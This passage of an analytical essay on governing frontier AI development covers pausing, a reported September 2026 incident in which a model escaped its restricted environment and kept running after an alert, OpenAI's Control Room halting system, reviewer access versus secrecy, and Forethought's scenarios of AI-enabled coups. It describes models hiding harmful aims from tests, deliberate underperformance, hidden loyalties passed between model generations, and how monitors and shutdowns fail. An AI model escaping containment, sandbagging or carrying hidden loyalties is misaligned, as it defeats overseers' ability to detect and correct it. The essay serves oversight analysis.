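Past success made the warnings easier to dismiss. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and Challenger's O-rings had shown damage on flights that returned safely. But a short run of successes is weak evidence of safety. The shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. Even if every flight had a 2 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent. An AI company that has completed 24 large training runs without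 a serious accident has similarly weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

### Three hours on September 20

OpenAI's incident of September 20, 2026, involved a much shorter chain of people. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the model escaping its restricted environment, according to TechSpot, and a human acknowledged the alert three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

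The model kept running for up to about 2 hours and 48 minutes, and almost nine tenths of that time came after a human had acknowledged the alert. Detection worked fairly well, which suggests that the company's main weakness was in stopping the model after a warning. Acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. A person who expects the machine to stop by itself may wait, just as managers at NASA relied on the second O-ring.

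Suppose, using invented numbers, that an automatic shutdown fails 5 percent of the time and an attentive person fails to stop the run promptly 5 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, both occur in 0.25 percent of emergencies. If confidence in the machine makes the person fail half the time, both occur in 2.5 percent, which is ten times as often but still better than having no backup.

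OpenAI may already have had a rule for this situation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes measures from August under which OpenAI would halt a run if nobody cleared an alert within 30 minutes. If the rule applied to this run, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the escape. TechSpot reports that OpenAI will not resume training this model and plans a fresh run instead, so stopping set OpenAI back by more than the days it spent paused.

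### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since centralized the power to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a system that tracks model workloads throughout the company's research and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem seems, they alert staff or suspend the job themselves by sending its identification number to Control Room. When that job next requests model output, the software that produces the output checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate.

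If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns, which should stop the work. On September 20, by contrast, a failure in the stopping mechanism let the run continue. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. One fault can therefore interrupt all this research at once, and managers who lose enough time to false stops may start to ask for exceptions.

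A faster halt does not shorten the time before somebody decides to use it. If a person had ordered such a halt on acknowledging the September alert, the model's output would have ended after at most 18 minutes and 35 seconds, with 18 minutes of that spent noticing the problem. Automatic action can save a little more time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors find that a model has reached the internet, and that it trains these models without an internet connection. Leveson and colleagues would probably value the disconnection more, since they consider removing a hazard more effective, and usually cheaper, than adding backups and alarms.

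On the flight deck, a junior sailor's signal protects the ship only because everyone else obeys it immediately. Similarly, in Control Room, a warning from one monitor or engineer can protect an AI project only if it reaches every relevant machine. Central command therefore makes warnings from the ranks more useful, especially when it acts quickly. This arrangement fails if staff must first persuade an executive who wants the run to continue.

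### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Aircraft carriers and air traffic control combined central command with error detection at every rank, but they did so under favorable conditions. Their technology was fairly stable, their staff practiced constantly, mistakes showed up quickly, and there was enough slack to stop. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

AI technology is not stable. OpenAI acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A method that catches one model's misbehavior may miss the next model's. Aircraft carriers once had a milder form of this problem. In the years after 1946, jets and angled decks forced crews to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft while at sea, with no manual. Rochlin and colleagues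 describe the Navy's written guidelines as a book of historical errors. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The Navy had far more aircraft in 1954, so the accident rate fell by less than the totals did, but the improvement was still enormous, and it took decades and many deaths. AI developers in 2026 seem closer to the Navy of 1954 than to the one Rochlin and colleagues admired in 1987, and they may not survive enough serious errors to learn the same way.

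Practice is easier to arrange. An aircraft carrier makes 8,000 to 10,000 landings in a typical deployment. An AI company starts few of its largest training runs in a year, but it runs many smaller jobs, and stopping these gives staff and software regular practice. It can also stage false alarms to see whether the person on duty stops the job. Such drills would have been an easy way to look for the fault that appeared on September 20. Staff learn less from them about judging a new danger, because whoever designs a drill must already have thought of the danger.

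Developers discover some failures much sooner than others. A monitor can detect within minutes that a model has left its permitted environment. But developers may not learn for months that training gave a model a harmful aim it conceals during tests, and by then they may have used it to help build other models. An engineer who stopped the original training run might never find out whether stopping it was a mistake. On a flight deck, colleagues can often tell the same day whether a sailor made the right call, which makes it easier to reward good judgment.

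A large lead would most directly provide slack. Companies a few months apart have a reason to resent every stop for a false alarm, but a dominant AI actor could tolerate many. It could also make its technology more stable by keeping the same model for a year while staff learned how it fails. A pause would then improve the internal checks as well as depend on them. But leaders have to leave the spare time alone, and they may cut it even without a close rival. The Navy cut two weeks from a carrier's training to save money while the Soviet Union was still fitting out its first large carrier.

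## Secrecy against theft and access for safety reviewers

A dominant AI actor can lose its lead over rivals overnight if somebody copies its model weights. A thief who instead learns the training methods can build similar models later. Either thief still needs enough computers to use what they stole, so theft helps a rival government far more than a small criminal group.

A leader that pauses is especially vulnerable to theft, because a rival that steals its best model can keep developing it while the leader waits. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to pause, pausing was the better choice as long as the chance that a rival overtook it stayed below one third. Suppose a rival can overtake only by stealing the weights, and always overtakes once it has them. If the risk of theft is 3 percent a month, the cumulative risk reaches one third after about 13 months. At 1 percent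 a month that takes about 40 months, so better security can allow a longer pause.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an American company's model weights. He has also said that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated their systems already.

One defense is *compartmentalization*, giving each person only the information their task requires. Suppose each employee who knows all the secrets has a 0.1 percent chance per year of passing them to a rival, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know everything, the chance of a leak within a year is 63 percent. If only 50 do, it is about 5 percent. Each safety reviewer given full access increases the chance of a leak.

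### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer has to know how the developer trained a model. If engineers rewarded the model for doing well on a safety test, a good score may show only that it learned the test. Training records may also contain the only sign that somebody has planted a secret loyalty in the model.

The reviewer needs all the internal test results, including the bad ones. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If a team tries 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A reviewer who sees only the version that passed cannot tell how many others failed.

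Incident reports matter to safety reviewers because a model may do things in daily work that it never did in tests. Its planned uses matter too, because a model that is safe enough to answer customers' questions may be too dangerous to write its successor's training code.

A need-to-know rule can withhold all of this even if nobody means to hide a danger. The training team knows the methods, the security team knows about the incidents, and a few executives know what they have promised the military. Compartmentalization creates, by design, a hidden profile, in which each person holds facts that the others lack. Somebody must also decide in advance what a reviewer needs to know, which is hard for a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

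Reviewers, however, can question a model on the project's own computers without holding a copy of the weights, so strict control of the weights hinders them little. The weights are also enormous files, so the project can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves its network. Methods are more difficult to protect, because a valuable one may fit on a page or in somebody's memory. Reviewers often need to know the methods too, so strict control of them hinders reviews much more.

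### Unsafe uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium 235, the explosive kind, from ordinary uranium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the atomic bombs, and the Army wanted information about them to stay there. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*, the chemist Bill Wilcox recalls that staff at Oak Ridge had to call uranium by a code name, under threat of prison. Another Oak Ridge worker told the museum about having no idea what the other plants were doing.

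Too much purified uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. In a storage room, the burst of radiation could kill people nearby, though the reaction would probably not cause an atomic explosion.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recounts how Los Alamos discovered that Oak Ridge was overlooking the danger of a uranium explosion. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium 235 wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to help, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. Segrè asked whether it wouldn't explode, and they hadn't known that it could. An Army official complained that this was why nobody should have told them anything.

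The Army had considered the risk and knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium, more than the plant would ever hold. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium 235. Feynman recalled that a hundredth as much was enough for a chain reaction in water. The minimum is actually about 0.8 kilograms, or one twenty-fifth, but the Army's idea of a safe amount was still far too high.

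J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had Segrè inspect the whole plant while two groups calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together. Feynman then went to the plant to explain the results. He found that the storage was even worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed boxes piled in one room but not those on the other side of the wall.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining neutrons, but Feynman thought nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. Oppenheimer had instructed him to say, if necessary, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge met its conditions, and Feynman now made full disclosure the condition. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant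 so that a single stuck valve would not let uranium build up. Feynman returned some months later and pointed at a symbol on the blueprints, unsure whether it was a valve, and the engineers found that they had missed a valve.

Other evidence supports parts of Feynman's account. Los Alamos had pressed for a permanent representative at Oak Ridge in 1943, but got permission only for Oppenheimer to visit. But Dixon Callihan (1985), who later led chain-reaction experiments at Oak Ridge, wrote in a letter to a nuclear engineering journal that he was confident the designers of one plant there, K-25, had recognized the danger early. Both men may be right, because K-25 enriched uranium as a gas, whereas Feynman describes solutions and powders, probably at the Y-12 plant. According to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*, Callihan set up a research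 group on the safety of the gas process in late 1945. The conversations Feynman describes are known mainly from his own recollection about thirty years later.

The Army let Segrè in to correct measurements, and he noticed the danger by chance. A reviewer allowed to see only the measurements might have missed it.

People who understood the physics very well also had accidents. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes four accidental chain reactions at Los Alamos itself between July 1945 and May 1946, two of them fatal. In the last, Louis Slotin was giving an impromptu demonstration of an experiment, by hand, in a cluttered room. Malenfant recommends that people with experience of similar work independently review every such experiment, and that operators who disagree stop until someone independent has looked at the problem.

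### What openness cost Los Alamos

Los Alamos shared information internally far more freely than Oak Ridge did. Its policy was never to withhold it from anyone whose work could benefit, and a weekly meeting gave all staff with scientific training a fairly complete picture of the project.

Feynman thought such openness also made people work faster. His computing group included young Army recruits who punched numbers into machines without knowing what the numbers meant. The group had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell the recruits what they were working on, the group solved nine in three months. Disclosure was probably not the only cause, because the group also had a new manager and began running several problems at once.

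But Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists with this broad access, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter compartments would have kept some secrets from him, but not all, because he worked on calculations for that bomb.

### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep the AI's abilities secret even from most of their own staff. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would wait longer, for fear that an announcement would cause a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead to an order to shut down. Secrecy would also become easier once AI did much of the research, because fewer people would need to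 know.

A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest models were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo is most worried about flaws that lead a model to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A single such flaw could be catastrophic once people trust the model with broad permissions.

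Outside researchers could help look for these flaws if they had access to the models. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the search and to checking the project's safety arguments. Openness would also let the public object to decisions while there was still time to change them, and would make it harder for a small group to use AGI to seize power unnoticed.

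Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He now expects rivals to race almost as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn of a secret American project even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo does not want to publish the weights. Under his proposal, a company would publish its best internal test scores and its case that its models are safe, and its employees could criticize that case without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company uses internally. He is not confident about the details, and he concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions.

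Commenters on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* raised the main security objection, that disclosure could show rivals which research directions work, help them raise money, and give them model outputs for distillation. American companies probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might learn a lot from disclosure. Some outside researchers might also misuse the models.

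Others replied that investors and people in the industry already mostly know what is going on, while the public can dismiss rumors as hype until a credible source confirms them. Filters could block dangerous requests, and people could read perhaps one in a thousand of the researchers' conversations with the models.

Security is a weak reason not to publish a safety case, which need not tell rivals much about how to build a model. It is a much stronger reason not to give thousands of researchers access to the models. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, as the House Homeland Security Committee concluded, even a few of those researchers could help China catch up.

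### Whether a single project would be harder to rob

Merging the Western AI projects might make theft harder. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that one project would have fewer security systems to defend and could probably use the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and China might attack sooner, before the defenses were ready. If the merged project grew very large, its extra staff and buildings would give thieves more ways in.

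Hadshar and Davidson do not know whether the better protection from a merger would outweigh the stronger motive to steal. A merger seems more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has great skill and the most to gain. A government could also demand strict security from several separate companies.

### Whom to inform and what to expose

A project can give reviewers access in several ways, each with its own risks.

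| Design | Who learns more | What could leak | What reviewers may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers with full access | A few people inside the project | Methods, results and plans | Problems that all insiders overlook |
| A separate inspector | One person or a small office outside the project | Whatever the inspector sees | Anything out of sight during a visit |
| Two teams with the same evidence | Twice as many reviewers | The contents of the shared file | Anything missing from the file |
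| Disclosure of capabilities without methods | The public and outside researchers | What the models can do, and perhaps their outputs | Flaws that only the training records reveal |

Cleared reviewers with full access can investigate any suspicion. Adding ten of them to the 50 people in the earlier example would raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 4.9 to 5.8 percent, which seems worth accepting if the reviewers are good. Malenfant's advice implies that reviewers should have experience training large models, but people with that experience may overlook the same problems as the developers.

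A separate inspector, as Segrè briefly was, can report a danger to the project's leaders without telling the staff any secrets. The boxes behind the wall suggest that the inspector should choose where to look and make repeat visits. Staff may also need to know the reasons for the inspector's orders, since they will face situations the orders do not cover.

Two teams that judge the same evidence separately can catch each other's reasoning errors. But both will miss anything the evidence leaves out, and adding more teams would not fix that.

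Disclosing a project's capabilities but not its methods informs by far the most people. The public can learn that the project has built something dangerous, but not how the danger arose. This kind of disclosure works best when a few reviewers can also see the methods.

### Test scores without the training data

Suppose a reviewer may see a model's test scores but not its training data, because the data would reveal the project's methods. The reviewer initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model is deceptive. The model then passes a test for deception of users. An honest model passes this test 95 percent of the time and a deceptive one normally passes only 10 percent of the time, so the result looks reassuring.

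But the test questions may have been in the training data. In that case a deceptive model could have learned the right answers, and would also pass 95 percent of the time. If this happens in one run in five, a deceptive model passes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 27 percent of the time. The chance that a model which passed is deceptive is then

0.3 × 0.27 / (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 11 percent.

A reviewer with access to the data could check whether it contained the questions. The chance of deception is only 4 percent if it did not, but still 30 percent if it did, because passing the test then provides no evidence. If the project continues whenever the risk is below 15 percent, a reviewer who sees only scores would approve every model that passed, and about a quarter of those approvals would be based on an uninformative test.

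The reviewer could write new questions and keep them secret until the test. A second pass would reduce the chance of deception from 11 percent to about 1 percent if the two results were independent. They might not be, because a model that had learned to recognize tests could pass both.

An inspector with access to the data could also search it for the original questions and tell the reviewer only whether they were there. This would reveal almost nothing about the project's methods. The search would find copies of the questions but could miss documents that taught the model how testers expect an honest model to behave. Somebody who could read widely in the data would be more likely to notice those.

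If the project lets no one check the data, the reviewer can refuse to accept the passing result, much as Feynman was ready to refuse responsibility for Oak Ridge. The project would then have to share more information or do without the reviewer's approval. That would put pressure on its leaders only if they needed the approval to proceed.

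## Internal checks against a leader who abuses power

A reviewer who finds something hidden in a model's training data would normally tell the chief executive. If the chief executive had it put there, the report would warn the person responsible. For a check on abuse to work, reviewers must be able to report to someone who can act against the leader and whose orders other people will follow.

### How AI could replace a coup's accomplices

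Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but a conventional coup needs many accomplices, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. Some soldiers must seize buildings, others must agree not to intervene, and officials and workers must then keep the country running.

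Suppose each person who knows of a plot has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others (the numbers here are invented). A plot that needs 100 people then has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 90 percent chance. AI systems that did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers could reduce the number of people a plot needs by that much, and Forethought describes three ways this might happen.

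The AI could be openly loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system later obeys an order to build a secret loyalty into the next model, because no law forbids it. In another scenario, an army trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

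An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Giving an AI such a loyalty unnoticed was very difficult when Forethought wrote, because it took a lot of technical work and testers could easily discover the results. But an executive whose AI systems did all the research could have each generation pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army bought a model that had it. Detection will improve too, though outside auditors may have weaker AI than the project they audit.

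Finally, a few people could have the best AI to themselves. A company may sensibly keep a model that is good at hacking or designing weapons away from the public and most of its staff, yet exempt its chief executive from the restriction. The chief executive could also tell the model to do badly on tests, so that nobody else would know how capable it was. This route seems the closest of the three to being possible, because it does not require any army or government to have deployed AI widely. It is also the one a pause would make easier if the leaders kept using models they had withdrawn from everyone else.

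Forethought combines the three routes in a story about Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government project. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. He makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself, on the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots. Reeves sees himself as preventing a disaster, and a real leader who abused power might well see himself the same way.

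### What the safeguards would do to a pause

Forethought's first safeguard is to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert hidden loyalties. A company's AI should also refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. These rules would delay a pause only if the models started judging whether a shutdown order was legitimate. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to refuse some orders but also to have an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment, and an AI project would need the same kind of switch.

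Audits for hidden loyalties would not slow a halt either, although they might delay a restart. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code, because planting a loyalty may take unusual techniques that leave traces there. A pause would help the auditors, since the model would stay the same while they worked. But if there is only one advanced project, nobody outside it may know enough to audit it, and the AI that the project uses to audit its own models may share the hidden loyalty.

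Security has to work against the most senior people in the project, who can demand access that a spy would have to steal. Forethought suggests that different human teams control different stages of development and that several people review all the code. Several people would also have to consent before anyone used a model without its usual restrictions. The project could record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and keep copies in several places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. None of these checks would delay an order to halt. But safety researchers need unrestricted models for some tests, so the consent rule could slow the work that the pause was meant to make time for.

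Forethought proposes distributing decision-making authority through strong independent boards, employees who keep their influence even after AI could replace them, and contracts that let a government or company veto especially dangerous projects. These checks are mostly powers to stop work, so they would not interfere with a pause, although a board's power to dismiss the leader could.

Sharing access to the models is harder to combine with a pause. Forethought wants board members, many employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties to have AI as capable as the executives have. How widely to share would depend on the danger:

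| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible, otherwise many independent people |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors |
| Hacking | First the people who defend critical systems, under close monitoring |
| Weapons research | Very few, with several government bodies overseeing them |

A project that wants both shared access and a reliable pause should keep the weights and have everyone use the models on its own computers, where it can cut them all off at once. If it gives out the weights, each recipient has to agree to stop, and a single refusal can defeat the pause. The pause should also apply to the project's executives. If they need to keep using a model during it, for example to study its flaws, outsiders should at least be able to see what they do with it.

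Forethought would avoid a single centralized project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. If a government created one anyway, Forethought would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalization, and would let several organizations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee it. Formal rules would forbid using the AI for anyone's political gain, and no official could decide too much alone. Overseers who reviewed a halt to the models afterwards would not delay it, but a committee that had to approve it first could take weeks. The companies selling access would lose money while the models were offline, so they would have a reason to lobby against a long pause.

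### Decency under pressure

These safeguards would also affect what the leader wants. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt 2024) likens a dominant AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers enormous power and corrupts even people who mean well. Cotton-Barratt thinks that most people have both good and bad motives, and that society rewards the good ones. Because others can partly see what someone is really like, becoming decent is often easier than pretending to be.

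Great power weakens this pressure. Other people can no longer do much to reward or punish the leader, and they may hide criticism and bad news. People willing to act badly to gain power are also more likely to get it, and may then find excuses for what they did. Cotton-Barratt developed this theory by reasoning and by questioning language models, so it is more a plausible theory than an established finding. If it is right, choosing a trustworthy leader at the start is not enough, because the job may change them. Colleagues who can refuse an order block particular abuses and also help to keep the leader decent.

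Cotton-Barratt also objects that, even under a leader who stays kind, everyone else would live at the project's mercy, which he compares to having a benevolent slave master. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, whether or not it ever happens. On this view, checks that only make good treatment likely are not enough, and the people affected need some power of their own. Cotton-Barratt thinks even a large coalition of countries might lack legitimacy without its citizens' consent.

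He accepts that this may not be decisive, and describes his essay as deliberately one-sided. Central control might still be the best option, because dispersed development could make high safety standards harder to maintain. If four developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to a standard, the chance that all four would do so is only 66 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single project.

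This is a serious argument against having many projects, but a much weaker one against dividing power inside a single project. A project can have one safety standard and still require several people to consent before it trains or releases a model. Several projects could, however, punish each other's misconduct, as Madison hoped rival ambitions would do in government. They would also have to compete for customers, whose own access to AI would make them harder to exploit. Forethought compared one Western project with several and found it very unclear which is better, but guessed that centralization would do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

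Cotton-Barratt also considers a compromise in which one project trains the most powerful models and licenses many companies to adapt and sell them. Whoever decides which companies get a license would have great power. For any such institution, he recommends that nobody gain too much control over who else has power. A chief executive who picks the board, the auditors and the head of security would go against this advice, even if each of these appointees had a veto.

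### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than most company boards. It ran a nonprofit that was the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023), and investors had no vote on the board. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists its six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley were independent. A majority required four votes, so the independent directors needed at least one insider's vote to dismiss Altman.

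Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. On November 16 the four signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They announced the decision the next day, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had removed from the board, quit the company that evening.

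Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, soon announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI's staff then signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate both men, and saying that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday, November 20. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return.

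Sutskever signed the letter too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The remaining directors, who had already replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear, held out at first. But Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

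The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. But the board needed managers to run the company, staff to do the work and Microsoft to supply computers, and almost none of them would accept its decision.

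The board also could not credibly threaten to let OpenAI collapse. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the employees' letter, which says the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That could be a reasonable position for directors who thought a project was too dangerous to continue. But Microsoft had offered to hire the employees, so they would have carried on the same work at a company the nonprofit did not control.

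### What witnesses later said about the dismissal

More details emerged from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, over its shift toward profit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026. Several witnesses said the board had trouble finding out what was going on. Toner said she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A safety board can do little if executives can get around it by misreporting what the lawyers said.

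Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible while most directors were friendly with Altman. He eventually wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to the independent directors. He explained that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear," according to Marketing AI Institute. Much of the evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked it with several of the people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

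Secrecy probably made the dismissal possible, but it also left the board without allies. The directors had not secured the support of Microsoft or the senior staff, and most employees did not know why the board had acted, though Murati could have told them. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had contributed to the decision, but that Murati never explained this to her team. She said Murati seemed to be waiting to see who would win, without realizing that her own choice could decide it. Murati was instead the first to sign the staff letter.

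The 747 signatures also made the staff look more united than they were. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Others had shares that might have become worthless. People with different aims thus acted together and defeated the board within days. The same joint action could have stopped a board that was abusing its power or equally have protected a chief executive who was abusing his, so the number of signatures was not evidence of which side was right.

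A board that wanted to do better would need to prepare before any dispute. It could require the company's computing suppliers to commit by contract to following the board if it dismissed the chief executive. It could also arrange for a successor who had agreed to serve and an independent investigator who could quickly tell staff what the evidence was. The board could then keep its discussions secret until it acted, and no one would have to guess at its reasons afterwards. OpenAI (2025) promised that its nonprofit would remain in control after a planned restructuring, but the crisis had already shown that formal control may achieve little without such preparations.

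Staff at a dominant AI actor could not so easily threaten to leave for an equally good competitor. That would help a board enforce its decisions, but it would also make it harder for staff to resist a bad leader. AI that could replace dissenting employees would weaken every check that depends on people.

### Whether a powerful project would keep its checks

Forethought admits that a leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Some safeguards can't be removed without another party's consent. A government, for instance, cannot by itself rewrite the terms on which it buys AI from a company. Others have few downsides, so a leader would struggle to justify abolishing them. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would take power if the chance arose easily but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. Finally,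 as long as nobody knows who will end up in charge, even powerful people have reason to want protection from whoever does.

These are good reasons to act early, but they lose much of their force once a project can ignore the other party to a contract and no longer needs to explain itself. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft got their way in 2023 because the company needed them, whereas the board had little besides its legal authority. A project that had automated its research and controlled its own computers and defenses might not need anyone. Forethought's note on world government says such a project might give power back to others, but this would be "the project's choice". Hadshar and Davidson ask what, concretely, would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had become that powerful.

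## Dissenters who leave and found rival developers

OpenAI's staff could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because they could leave to work elsewhere. Employees whose leader overrules them can also leave more quietly, by resigning and starting their own company. A dominant AI actor that enforces unity by ignoring its dissenters might therefore create a close rival where it had none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading developer is 24 months ahead of its nearest rival. A group of its senior researchers leaves to found a competitor. They need six months to raise money and get computers, and nine more to rebuild what they remember. The developer's lead falls to 15 months on the day they resign, and a one-year pause would now use up four fifths of it instead of half.

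### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissenters can leave an organization (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* makes them put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because leaders pay more attention to people they might lose.

But an organization can also lose its best critics through exit. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts Hirschman's attempt to explain why Nigeria's railways competed so badly with trucks. The businesses most likely to complain had quickly switched to trucks, and the managers hardly minded the lost revenue because the government subsidized the railways. Hirschman thought a public school could suffer similarly when the parents who cared most about quality moved their children elsewhere.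 In such cases a "tight monopoly" could be better, since the most demanding customers would have to stay and complain.

A dominant AI actor comes close to such a monopoly on advanced AI work, so its dissenters may argue longer before they leave. That helps only if the leaders have some reason to listen, and a project with guaranteed government funding could be as indifferent as the railways were. The worst case may be that only the most alarmed employees leave, because the leaders would then be rid of their critics without losing enough people to worry about it.

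Hirschman also pointed out that some people cannot escape an organization's effects by leaving it. Parents who choose a private school still live among the public school's graduates. A researcher who quits an AI company still faces the same danger from its models, which is a reason to stay and argue, or to leave in a way that still affects what happens.

### Why disagreements produce new firms

Economists call a company a *spin-off* if its founders left another firm in the same industry. *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2010) offers a theory in which employees leave to found such companies because they disagree with their employer about strategy. The theory was hard to build because, as *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) explains, rational people who talk to each other should not go on disagreeing. If they start from the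 same assumptions, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence until they agree. Lasting disagreement therefore requires different starting assumptions, evidence that people have not shared, or too much faith in one's own judgment.

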